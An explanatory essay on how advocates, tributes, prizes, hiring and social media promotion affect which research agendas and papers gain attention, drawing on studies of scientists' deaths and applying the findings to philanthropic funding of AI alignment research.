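# How advocates shape which research agendas are pursued, and what alignment funders can do about it

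## What it means for a research agenda to depend on its advocates

A research agenda is a line of work larger than one paper, with a stated problem, a proposed way to solve it and a series of projects along the way. Most fields have more agendas than people to pursue them, so researchers argue for the ones they believe in, and some argue better, or from more influential positions, than others. An advocate (some sources say "champion") is a person or group that puts reputation and effort into getting others to take up an agenda. Sociologists and economists of science have studied how much advocates change what a field values. The same question now matters to philanthropists who fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, because a handful of organisations decide where most of that money goes.

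Suppose that two agendas are equally promising but only one has a persuasive advocate. In a field that judged work purely on its merits, both would get the same money and people. Otherwise, the other agenda may sit for years in an old paper or forum post, even though nobody ever decided against it. An agenda is unadvocated if somebody has stated it but nobody has promoted it to funders or potential recruits. It is neglected if it gets less effort than its expected value warrants. An agenda can be both, but a weak idea that nobody promotes is unadvocated without being neglected, and a strong idea with a tireless advocate can still be neglected because too few people work on it.

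### From first notice to first failure

Advocacy can affect a research agenda when people first notice it, when somebody funds it, when it takes on staff, and when its first results disappoint.

Many research ideas go unnoticed because reading takes time. For Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, reviewers gathered about 3,300 candidate links, kept about 800 and spent about two hours on each entry. They tried to include early, half-formed ideas but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. An advocate can make an idea legible by giving talks, teaching it to students and writing an introduction that a busy reader will finish. Leaders also affect what observers count as an agenda. On the survey's *Methodology* page, the reviewers say that an agenda can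 be defined by similar methods or aims, or by "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and they describe their latest grouping as less "charisma-based" than the previous year's. An idea without a leader may therefore never be listed as an agenda.

A funding decision can depend on very few conversations. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant from this organisation, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed is valuable to a funder that expects powerful AI within a few years, and Coefficient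 says the faster process is meant especially for grants clearly above its bar. But when two people decide in under two weeks, an agenda whose case has not reached them has little chance of being considered.

Staff matter because few agendas are one person's work. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) point out in *Death of the Salesman, but Not the Sales Force* that scientific movements often need a critical mass of contributors before they make progress, and that scientists promote a line of work partly to recruit more contributors. A funder can also recruit the person an agenda lacks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of Coefficient's AI staff, describes a routine in which grantmakers identify a gap, headhunt a founder for a project to fill it and help that founder start. The funder in effect becomes the project's first advocate, but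 it can do this only for gaps its own staff have noticed.

After an agenda's first disappointment, somebody has to argue for a second try, because a failed experiment rarely shows whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was clumsy. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history built on a database of dated events, describes two alignment agendas that lost institutional support. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, lost its oldest institution in 2024 when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from research to communications and policy, although nobody had solved the agenda's problems. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, lost its main institutional backer the same year when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

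Neither case clearly shows an agenda depending on its advocates. According to the same history, donors had already stopped finding abstract theory convincing around 2020 and 2021, as large neural networks came to dominate AI, so they may have judged it on its merits before the institution was lost. Work on both agendas also continued. The *Shallow review* lists ten outputs on agent foundations for the year to November 2025, and six on debate, a scalable oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides.

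### Promotion, validation and two kinds of efficiency

Azoulay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of signal that can raise the standing of a piece of work. Interested promotion comes from the author and from others who gain from the work's success or are close to the author, such as former students, co-authors and colleagues whose own standing rises with the subfield. Disinterested validation comes from parties with no stake in the work, such as a prize committee or anonymous users.

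A record label that advertises a song is engaged in interested promotion. Listeners in the Columbia MusicLab experiment instead saw how popular each song was with other anonymous participants, a form of disinterested validation because those participants had no evident reason to push one band over another. The experimenters divided the listeners into separate groups, so the same song could gain a different early following in each, and its early popularity influenced its later popularity. Honest signals can therefore also distort which songs succeed. Sociologists call the tendency for recognition to go to those who already have it the Matthew effect. Azoulay and colleagues judge that disinterested validation has a real but fairly small effect in science, and they ask whether interested promotion has a larger one.

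A colleague's recommendation sounds neutral and is less self-serving than an author's own pitch, but the colleague, unlike a prize committee, has not agreed to consider a range of candidates. Most advocates of research agendas are in the same position. They can say a great deal about their own proposal but have no duty to compare it with proposals that nobody has put forward.

Whether any of this does harm depends on what one wants from a field. Informational efficiency is the degree to which a field applies its own standards consistently, so that equally good work gets equal recognition. Allocative efficiency is the degree to which effort goes where it does the most good, regardless of the field's current standards. Suppose a field values high scores on a certain benchmark, and two teams score equally well. If the team with the famous leader gets twice the citations, the field is informationally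 inefficient. Giving both teams equal credit would correct this, but their effort may still be wasted, because the benchmark may not measure anything that matters.

Studies of citations and prizes can mostly test only the first kind of efficiency, but funders care about the second. More consistent judgement would help an overlooked agenda that already meets the field's standards, but would do little for one whose value those standards miss.

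### Why merit is hard to see

In a financial market, a trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it and profit even if everyone else disagrees. In a roughly similar way, a researcher who believes in an unpopular idea can sometimes turn it into a technology that sceptics cannot deny. Azoulay and colleagues give the polymerase chain reaction and CRISPR gene editing as examples, but they regard such correctives as fairly weak. Most ideas never become a product, and scientists have reason to conform because their careers depend on their colleagues' opinions.

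Researchers who study the problem usually rely on citations, which measure attention but only imperfectly measure what readers think of a work. Negative citations are a small part of the difficulty. Azoulay and colleagues report an earlier finding that only 2.4% of citations in immunology are negative. Authors may also cite what they expect referees to approve of, whatever they privately think. A lack of citations is even harder to interpret. In Azoulay and colleagues' sample of work by elite life scientists, 49% of articles received no citations in a given year, excluding self-citations. Some of those papers had readers who thought little of them and some presumably had no readers at all, but citation counts don't distinguish the two.

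An agenda with no money or staff is ambiguous in the same way. Nobody may have advocated for it, competent people may have examined and rejected it, or people may think well of it but find that it needs too much to try, such as years of theory, scarce data or more computing power than an outsider can get. A funder should evaluate an agenda that nobody advocated for, but reconsider one that experts rejected only if their reason no longer holds, for instance because an experiment that was impossible five years ago is now cheap. If the agenda needs too much to try in full, the funder should start with a pilot, a small, time-limited test with a pass mark fixed in advance, provided that a small version of the work can produce useful evidence.

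The three are hard to tell apart from outside, since rejections leave little public record. *Methodology* describes a search for published technical critiques of each alignment agenda and reports that they were "somewhat rare". A refused grant is also poor evidence that the funder thought the work was bad, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. In a reply under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker lists reasons why organisations that the funder thinks well of still lack money. One is that they are waiting for staff to investigate them, which an outsider can't distinguish from a rejection.

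### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment is part of technical AI safety, which the *Shallow review* defines as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. The review sorts a year of this work into about 70 agendas. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained model. Others design procedures for getting useful work out of a model, on the assumption that it is working against its developers.

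The philanthropic money comes from few sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, compares 13 funders. Its figures are often best guesses and cover AI safety broadly, including policy. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No, but some open calls |
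| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Seven others together | about $32M | about $138M | Five of the seven |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total, so its share is shrinking even as its giving grows. The last column is more relevant to advocacy, since funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than a tenth of the total. Funders choose recipients for the rest mainly through their own searches, advisers and calls on set themes, which favours people they already know or can easily find.

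Philanthropy is only one source of funding. AI companies pay for their own safety work, and the *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on a single approach, adjusting models by training on their outputs. Governments also fund safety work, and according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, public money overtook philanthropy around 2023. However, that history counts only itemised grants, which total about $764 million from 2005 to mid-2026. Coefficient alone is on track to commit more than that this year.

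Several features of the field leave room for advocacy. One funder supplies half the money, so its blind spots become the field's, whereas with many independent funders a proposal that one dismissed might appeal to another. The work also aims at systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to test their ideas on today's models, and they disagree about which tests to trust. An alignment method can still prove itself in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, became standard practice in industry, and *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. But that method also made products better. An agenda that would be useful only with much more powerful systems cannot win over doubters this way, so it depends more on somebody making the case. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call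 for founders of new organisations, speaks of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which suggests that the funder itself thinks good opportunities are missed for lack of someone to pursue them.

### Advocacy as evidence

One can reasonably argue that this dependence is not a defect. People who know an idea best are the most likely to see its worth, and someone who gives up other work to pursue it is risking their own time on that judgment. Azoulay and colleagues call it "a worrying sign" when producers will not stand by their own work, and note that colleagues could take a failure to promote it as a bad signal. They also cite evidence from grant review that insiders are biased towards their own area but judge it more accurately. On this view, the lack of an advocate is evidence against an agenda, because the people who know it best were not convinced by it.

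Whether an agenda has advocates is useful evidence of its quality only to the extent that good agendas find advocates more often than poor ones do. Suppose that 20 of 100 agendas are good, and that advocates take up 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. Then 28 agendas have advocates, 12 of them good, and 72 do not, 8 of them good. A funder who picks at random from the agendas with advocates has a 43% chance of picking a good one, compared with 20% when picking from all 100 and 11% when picking from those without advocates. It would therefore be foolish to ignore advocates, but a funder who considers only agendas that have them will miss 8 of the 20 good ones. If people became advocates because they were confident or had well-placed jobs, and so took up good and poor agendas at the same rate, having an advocate would be no evidence that an agenda was good.

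Nobody can infer the true rates from a list of funded projects, because the successful agendas may have succeeded through merit, advocacy or both. To separate the two, researchers can look for cases where the amount of promotion changes but the work does not. Azoulay and colleagues found such cases in the early deaths of eminent scientists, whose published papers could no longer change.

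## What happens to work when its author dies or wins recognition

When a scientist dies, friends and former students may begin to commemorate them, but the scientist can no longer give talks, teach courses or answer critics. If readers judged papers purely on content, the death would not affect how often they cited the scientist's work. An effect on citations is therefore a sign that promotion matters. Prizes and grants allow a similar test when there are more good candidates than places, because some winners and losers were about equally good when the judges decided.

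The idea of studying deaths comes from research on artists and politicians, and Azoulay and colleagues use two cases from that research in *Death of the Salesman, but Not the Sales Force*. Elizabeth Fyfe, a young etcher, died of tuberculosis in 1933, aged 34. While she was in hospital, her teachers, friends and collectors organised an exhibition with a catalogue, and her dealer printed her plates when she no longer could. Her reputation outlasted those of etchers who had been at least as well known. Warren Harding, a fairly popular US president, died in 1923, so he could not defend himself over the Teapot Dome scandal, and his former supporters had good reason to let him take the blame.

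Azoulay and colleagues call the author the salesman and the author's supporters the sales force. An early death ends the author's own promotion of the work and may prompt supporters to promote it more. If citations then fall, the author's promotion mattered more, and if they rise, the supporters' did. If citations don't change, promotion might have no effect or the two effects might cancel out.

### Citations to the papers of 720 scientists

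Azoulay and colleagues started with about 12,400 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5% of their profession, and identified 720 who died between 1969 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 64. They used only papers on which the scientist was the last author, the position that biomedical researchers reserve for the head of the laboratory. They matched 27,147 of the deceased scientists' papers, about 60% of those eligible, with 454,599 papers by 8,326 elite scientists who were still alive.

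A control paper had to come from the same journal and year as the dead scientist's paper, have a similar number of authors, and have a last author at about the same career stage. A paper did not qualify if its last author had worked with the dead scientist or if the two papers were on closely related topics, because the death might then have affected the control as well.

For example, the geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, was the last author of a 1993 paper in *Science*. One of its 34 matches was a paper published in the same journal that year by the laboratory of Gerald Crabtree, a Stanford pathologist. Both men were born in 1946 and finished their highest degrees in 1971. By the end of 2002, Herskowitz's paper had 218 citations and Crabtree's had 214. The papers were in very different subfields and the two men never collaborated, so Crabtree's paper gives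 some idea of what would have happened to Herskowitz's if he had lived.

The controls are necessary because citations to nearly every paper eventually decline, whether or not its author is alive. Each control paper takes on the date of death of the scientist it matches, which gives it a "before" and an "after" too. The question is whether the dead scientists' papers did better after that date than the controls did. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

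expected citations in a year = exp(a × after + b × after × died + effects of the paper, its age and the calendar year)

Here "after" is 1 in the years following the real or assigned death and 0 before it, and "died" is 1 for papers whose author really died. The term *a* captures changes common to both groups, so *b* captures the change specific to the dead scientists' papers. Azoulay and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.071. Since exp(0.071) is 1.074, an author's death raised citations by 7.4% on average, compared with papers whose authors lived. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with effects from about 1% to 14%.

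Two checks make the rise in citations after a scientist's death more believable. Before the deaths, citations to the two groups of papers followed the same trend, so the dead scientists' work was not already gaining citations faster. Also matching papers on their number of earlier citations gave a slightly larger rise, about 8.5%. How long the effect lasts is less clear. Azoulay and colleagues describe it as long-lasting, but it was strongest in the first three or four years, and in some versions of the analysis it had faded by the fourth or fifth.

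The effect also varied widely between papers. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each scientist's papers by the citations they had received before the death. Citations to the least-cited tenth rose by 91%. Citations to the most-cited tenth rose by 19%, and those to papers in the top 1% of all biomedical papers of their year rose by 17%. Citations to the middle half of each scientist's papers did not rise.

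The 91% rise starts from very few citations. If a neglected paper was receiving one citation every two years, it would now receive about one a year, or four or five extra over a decade. A famous paper with 20 citations a year would gain 34 over a decade from a rise of only 17%. The famous papers may well have gained more readers, even though the neglected ones gained most in proportion.

The rise for obscure papers is the most useful result for anyone looking for overlooked work. Papers chosen for their low citation counts tend to recover somewhat, but the living scientists' least-cited papers had the same chance to recover, and the dead scientists' gained many more citations. Some of these papers must therefore have contained something that other scientists found worth citing once they looked. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the papers had been neglected mainly because many scientists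 had never read them, not because scientists had judged them poor. The lack of any gain for papers in the middle is harder to explain this way, since a scientist whose best and most obscure papers are both attracting new readers might be expected to attract some to the rest as well.

### Why colleagues seem to matter more than the author

To find out who was drawing attention to the papers, Azoulay and colleagues searched a database of biomedical literature for articles celebrating the scientists themselves, such as obituaries, interviews, award notices and volumes in a scholar's honour. They counted articles from one year before to four years after each scientist's death, or the death date assigned to a living control. At least one such article appeared for 49% of the dead scientists, compared with 6% of the living controls. Part of the gap is automatic, because nobody writes obituaries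 of the living. But that is also why deaths are informative, since they give colleagues an occasion to praise someone's work that they would not otherwise have had for years, if ever.

Where Azoulay and colleagues could establish the relationship, almost 60% of the people who wrote these articles were the scientist's former collaborators, mentors or trainees. Others worked in the same field or institution, and only 15% had no evident connection. The extra citations came from a much wider circle. Former co-authors and people who had never worked with the scientist increased their citations by similar proportions. The rise looked larger among researchers in the same subfield or at the same institution, but those differences could be due to chance. Many strangers seem to have read the papers after a small group of associates commemorated the scientist.

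Azoulay and colleagues tried to measure how much of the rise depended on this public recognition. They predicted each paper's later citations from information available before the death, including its journal, age and earlier citations, and compared the predictions with the actual counts. Papers by dead scientists exceeded their predictions by more than papers by living ones, but the advantage shrank by almost half once the researchers accounted for how many celebratory articles each scientist had received. In a simpler version of the test, they attributed 41% of the effect of death to recognition. The share was 37% when they excluded citations from the first five years and all citations from co-authors and commemorators.

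Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence "merely suggestive". Death struck these scientists more or less at random, but the tributes were not randomly distributed. Colleagues may have written more about people whose work was about to become important anyway, in which case the work's promise would explain both the tributes and the citations. Most of the effect also remains unexplained. Some of it may have come from conversations and lectures that left no record, and some from rivals who cited the work more freely once its author was no longer a competitor.

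The comparison between authors and colleagues rests on the net change in citations. Citations rose even though death ended the author's own efforts, so what the colleagues added outweighed what the author had been contributing. Azoulay et al. suggest two reasons, neither of which they could test. A group of former students can speak at more conferences than one person can, and praise from colleagues sounds less self-serving.

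Some details fit this account. Citations rose by 13% for scientists with more co-authors than the median, but by a statistically insignificant 2.5% for those with fewer. They also rose about twice as much for scientists who had promoted themselves less, measured by how often they cited their own papers in unrelated work, though this difference could be due to chance. Other details fit less well. Scientists with more trainees and co-authors were no more likely to receive a public tribute, and self-promoters were slightly more likely to receive one.

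Self-promotion may still be useful. These scientists had spent decades making their work known by the time they died, and much of the benefit would have outlived them. They may also have won their supporters by promoting their work well. But what happened after their deaths suggests that an idea is at a disadvantage if its author is its only advocate, even if the author is eminent and energetic. The second and third people willing to vouch for a research agenda may therefore matter a great deal.

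### When the signal comes from a neutral party

Prizes and grants show what validation does when it comes from a disinterested party. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied 424 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. Appointment is a major honour and comes with a large research budget. They compared these investigators with 2,375 scientists who had won respected early-career prizes in the same fields.

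The researchers first compared papers written after the appointment, matching the scientists on their earlier records. The new investigators' papers received 12% more citations than the other scientists' papers. When the researchers also matched the papers by journal, the gap shrank by more than a third. Much of the apparent effect of prestige was probably due to better work, which the institute's money may have helped pay for.

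They therefore turned to papers that the scientists had published before the appointment, which the money could not have improved. They matched 3,636 pairs of papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and almost the same citation history. After the appointment, citations to the winners' papers rose only slightly. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained little or nothing. Those published in the year just before it gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, which would lift an average paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The study appeared in a journal in 2014, and The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* reports a 12% rise for papers published just before the appointment.

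The gain was larger when readers had less to go on. It was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated among papers that covered newer topics or drew on several fields. Younger and less-cited scientists also gained more. A new research agenda is usually unfamiliar, crosses fields and has few results that an outsider can check. If the pattern holds beyond biomedicine, endorsements will matter most for agendas like this, which people have the least evidence to judge for themselves.

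Recognition can also affect who gets funding later. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line in a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000.

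Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners pulled ahead because the first grant let them do better research. Having won a grant seemed to be an advantage in itself, and part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for later grants. If an applicant narrowly misses a grant and stops applying, the field may lose a neglected agenda that the reviewers thought nearly as good as the ones they funded.

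Deaths raised citations across a scientist's work and Howard Hughes appointments barely did, but this does not necessarily mean that promotion by colleagues is more powerful than neutral recognition. The effects on recent papers look similar. Citations rose about 10% for papers from the last three years before a death, and The Scientist reports a 12% rise for papers from just before an appointment. The clearer difference is that an appointment drew attention mainly to what the scientist had just published, while a death also drew attention to older papers that few people had read, perhaps because tributes usually look back over a whole career.

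### What other researchers do after a death

Citations to old papers are weak evidence of where a field will go next. An advocate who wins attention for one agenda may also discourage people from trying another. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and examined who published in those scientists' subfields afterwards.

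They had to define a subfield without relying on citations or collaborations, since a death might change both. They started from each paper the scientist had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find articles on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts. One of Herskowitz's later papers, on how yeast forms spores, produced a subfield of 72 related articles. The full set had 3,076 subfields around the dead scientists and 31,142 similar ones around living scientists. The researchers left out the dead scientists' own papers so that a subfield could not shrink merely because the scientist had stopped publishing.

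After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the controls. Scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of the field, shifted the same way. The changes grew over time, and after five years non-collaborators' additional papers had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

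The additional papers were also unusually successful. The researchers sorted the non-collaborators' papers by how many citations they eventually received, compared with all biomedical papers of the same year:

| Eventual citation rank | Change in number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
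| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures could easily be due to chance, but the last three could not. Almost all the growth came from papers that went on to be widely cited.

Most of these papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. They did not overturn what the field believed, and a separate measure of how far new work displaces old work showed no sign of a revolution.

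The stars rarely had the formal power to keep outsiders out of their subfields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by a statistically insignificant 4% in those of the others.

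Collaborators may keep protecting a subfield after the star has gone. The influx of newcomers was smaller where scientists shared a narrow set of ideas, where they mostly worked with one another, and where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of the funding. Many of these differences are too imprecisely estimated to be certain, and the researchers treat them as correlations. The influx may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that with the star gone and the collaborators publishing less, more unsolved problems were left for newcomers to work on.

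### How the two studies of deaths fit together

The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The study that finds a scientist's work becoming more popular after death counts citations to papers the scientist had already published. The study that finds the field moving on without that work counts new papers by other people. Both counts can rise at once, and there is some direct evidence that they did. In the subfields that lost a star, non-collaborators published about 8% more papers that cited the star's work and about 16% more that did not, so the share of their papers citing the star fell even as the number rose.

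In *Death of the Salesman*, Azoulay and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A death gives supporters a temporary platform to praise the scientist's work, but they cannot use it to keep newcomers out unless they control the field. The death therefore reveals informational inefficiency, because equally good papers get unequal attention, but it may improve allocative efficiency by letting better ideas into the field.

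The evidence that newcomers improved the science is weaker than the evidence that attention is unequal. The claim that they brought better ideas depends largely on how often other scientists cited them, and the first study found that promotion increases citations. Newcomers to a fashionable topic may have had active supporters of their own. They also moved effort from other subfields rather than publishing more in total, and nobody knows what those subfields lost. The largest influx came where the star's own work had been losing momentum, which suggests that a dominant advocate does the most harm late in a research agenda. Azoulay and colleagues point out that some gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

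An advocate may therefore rescue sound work from obscurity and also, without meaning to, persuade others to stay away from the problem. A funder that hears mainly from the leaders of existing agendas will see the rescued work but cannot easily see the projects that people decided not to start.

### Who and what these studies leave out

The two studies of deaths cover only the elite of one profession, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Papers by famous scientists get read anyway, so promotion might do more for unknown ones. But unknown scientists have fewer supporters, attract fewer tributes and may be less persuasive when promoting their work. Azoulay and colleagues compared more and less eminent scientists in their sample and found no clear pattern, though everyone in it was successful by ordinary standards.

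Biomedicine is also unusual because its researchers mostly work in small, fairly separate subfields, each with a few leading laboratories. Newcomers might find it easier to enter a field such as pure mathematics, where people often work alone, and harder to enter one that depends on expensive shared equipment. A death is also an unusual occasion for promoting someone's work. People who would normally be suspicious of a colleague's praise may accept it in an obituary, and the praise comes years after publication, when it is easier to tell which work has lasted. An advocate asking a funder to back an untested idea has neither advantage.

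Most importantly for neglected agendas, these studies cover only published papers. Somebody had thought each idea worth pursuing, found the money and got the work past a journal's reviewers, who may have been influenced by the author's name. Even the "neglected" papers came from the laboratories of some of the most successful scientists in the world. The calculation also drops papers that nobody cited in any observed year, so the 91% rise doesn't cover work that stayed completely unnoticed. An idea that a junior researcher mentioned once at a seminar and then abandoned for lack of interest would not appear in the data.

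## How ideas spread through hiring, social media and citation

Early deaths and narrow funding decisions are close to natural experiments, but they are rare and mostly involve scientists who were already doing well. To study more cases, researchers have used ordinary records, such as which departments hired whom, which papers popular social media accounts shared and when citations to an old paper began to rise. These records cover whole fields, including machine learning, where most alignment researchers work. But people decide whom to hire and what to share partly on merit, so it is harder to tell whether an idea spread because somebody promoted it or because it was good.

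### Topics that arrive with a new colleague

Researchers who move to a new university bring their interests with them. Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to work out how particles interact, spread partly because universities hired a few young researchers from a single institution. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked for the same process in the 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

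The researchers had publication lists for 2,583 professors, about 200,000 papers, and knew when each professor had joined their department. Experts drew up keywords for five topics. Whenever a department took up a topic, the researchers checked who had published on it there first. They counted the topic as arriving through hiring if that person was a new professor who had already worked on it, but not if that person was already on the staff.

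Departments took up one of the five topics 241 times, and in 88 of those cases (37%) they did so through hiring. In 81% of the 88 cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one, where prestige means success in placing graduates as professors elsewhere. This is largely because only 12% of computer science professors work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

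Coincidence will make some topics seem to arrive through hiring. To estimate how many, Morgan and colleagues randomly shuffled paper titles among the professors, kept each professor's publication dates the same, and counted again.

| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for auctions and similar games) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computing (updating results without starting again) | 39% | 20% |
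| Topic modelling (sorting documents by theme) | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first four gaps, but deep learning shows almost no gap. Deep learning may have become so popular that existing professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it. If so, having a specialist on staff matters most for topics that are not yet fashionable, though one exception among five topics is weak evidence for that. The records also do not show that the new hires persuaded anyone. A department could have hired a quantum computing specialist because it already wanted to enter the field.

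### A simulated epidemic of ideas

Hiring records cannot show whether prestigious universities spread more ideas because their ideas are better, so Morgan and colleagues simulated the spread of ideas and set the quality of each one. They used a network built from the careers of 5,032 professors, which linked the university that trained each professor to the one that employed them. Half of the professors had trained at 18 of the 205 universities.

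In the simulation, an idea starts at one university. Each university that adopts it gets one chance per link to pass it to the universities that hired its graduates, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The simulation ends when no more universities adopt the idea. *p* stands for the idea's quality, on the assumption that better ideas convince people more often. Because *p* does not depend on where the idea started, famous universities in the simulation have no better ideas than others, and their fame does not make their ideas more convincing.

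Prestigious universities still had a large advantage, because their graduates work in more places. Very good ideas spread widely from most starting points, but mediocre ones did so only if they started near the top. Morgan and colleagues express the trade-off as an adjusted quality score:

p* = −p / ln(1 − d)

Here *d* is the university's place in the prestige ranking, with 0.1 for the top tenth, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. Ideas with the same *p\** reach roughly the same share of universities. By this formula, an idea from the top tenth with a *p* of 0.05 spreads about as far as an idea from the fifth tenth with a *p* of 0.33, which is more than six times as convincing. An idea from the ninth tenth would need a *p* of about 1.09, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

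Ideas also spread through conferences, reading and social media, so the researchers gave each university that adopted an idea a chance to pass it to one random university that it could not reach through hiring. Ideas from the least prestigious universities then did modestly better, but the top universities kept most of their lead.

Some topics arrive with new staff more often than chance would explain. That result was observed, but the disadvantage of starting at a low-prestige university appears only in the simulation, and nobody has measured *p* for a real idea. If prestigious universities do have better ideas, they deserve some of their advantage. But if people also overrate work from famous places, the true advantage could be larger than the simulated one. The value of *p* measures how easily an idea catches on, and a wrong idea can catch on if it is easy to explain. Still, the simulation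 shows that ideas can spread unequally without any bias or salesmanship, so an agenda from an obscure university could stay unknown even in a field that judges every idea fairly.

### Promoting a job candidate

If researchers bring their topics to the places that hire them, anything that helps a researcher get hired may also help their topic. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether promotion helps researchers get hired, using 519 economists who were looking for jobs in 2022 and 2023. They posted a tweet about each candidate's main paper from the same account. For a randomly chosen group of candidates, they also asked an established economist in the candidate's field to share the tweet with a short comment.

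Tweets in the promoted group averaged about 4,900 views, compared with 900 in the other group. Promoted candidates also received about one more campus visit invitation, on top of an average of 5.4, and 0.4 more job offers, on top of an average of 3, though the difference in offers could be due to chance.

The promoter's academic standing seems to have mattered more than the size of their audience. Candidates whose promoters had above-average citation records received 2.1 more campus invitations than those with less-cited promoters, while promoters with fewer followers got better results. The warmth of the comment made little difference. *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary, suggests that the tweets may have told recruiters whose work a candidate's research resembled. Busy recruiters may find that useful even if they learn nothing about how good the candidate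 is.

The effect on hiring is less certain than the effect on views. A fifth of the candidates did not report their results, and the effect on campus invitations could be zero under cautious assumptions about them. In both groups, 92% of those who replied had found a job, so promotion may have given people more choice without keeping more of them in research. Candidates from leading universities gained more from promotion than others, so it may add to the advantage they already have from prestige.

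### Does sharing a paper raise its citations?

Machine learning researchers publish far more than anyone can read, and many rely on a few social media accounts to choose what they read. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied two of these accounts on Twitter, now X, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Both share new papers regularly, have large audiences and do not focus on promoting their own work.

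The researchers paired 6,890 of the papers that AK shared, and 955 of those that Komatsuzaki shared, with control papers that neither had shared. The papers in each pair came from the same venue and year, covered similar topics and had authors with similar citation records. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls. Those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their controls.

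The obvious objection is that the two men pick better papers. To address it, Weissburg and colleagues used the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They assumed that a tweet does not change a paper's review score, so any difference in scores between shared and unshared papers must reflect a difference in the papers themselves. They then subtracted that difference from the difference in citations:

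effect = (highly cited − highly scored, among shared papers) − (highly cited − highly scored, among controls)

Each term is the proportion of papers above a chosen cut-off. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. If they were also 4 points more likely to have high review scores, the correction would reduce the 19-point estimate to 15. The actual corrected estimates were smaller than the uncorrected ones but above zero at every cut-off.

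This correction works only if the qualities that attract citations raise review scores by a similar amount, and there is good reason to doubt that. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found almost no relationship between review scores at a major machine learning conference and how much a paper later redirected research. He also cites earlier work that found only a weak link between scores and citations. AK and Komatsuzaki may therefore be good at spotting papers that would become popular anyway, and review scores would not reveal this. They shared half of the papers within a day of release, before anyone could have cited them, but they could already see which ones came from famous laboratories. Weissburg and colleagues could not control for the authors' institutions, and they acknowledge that settling the question would require a randomised trial.

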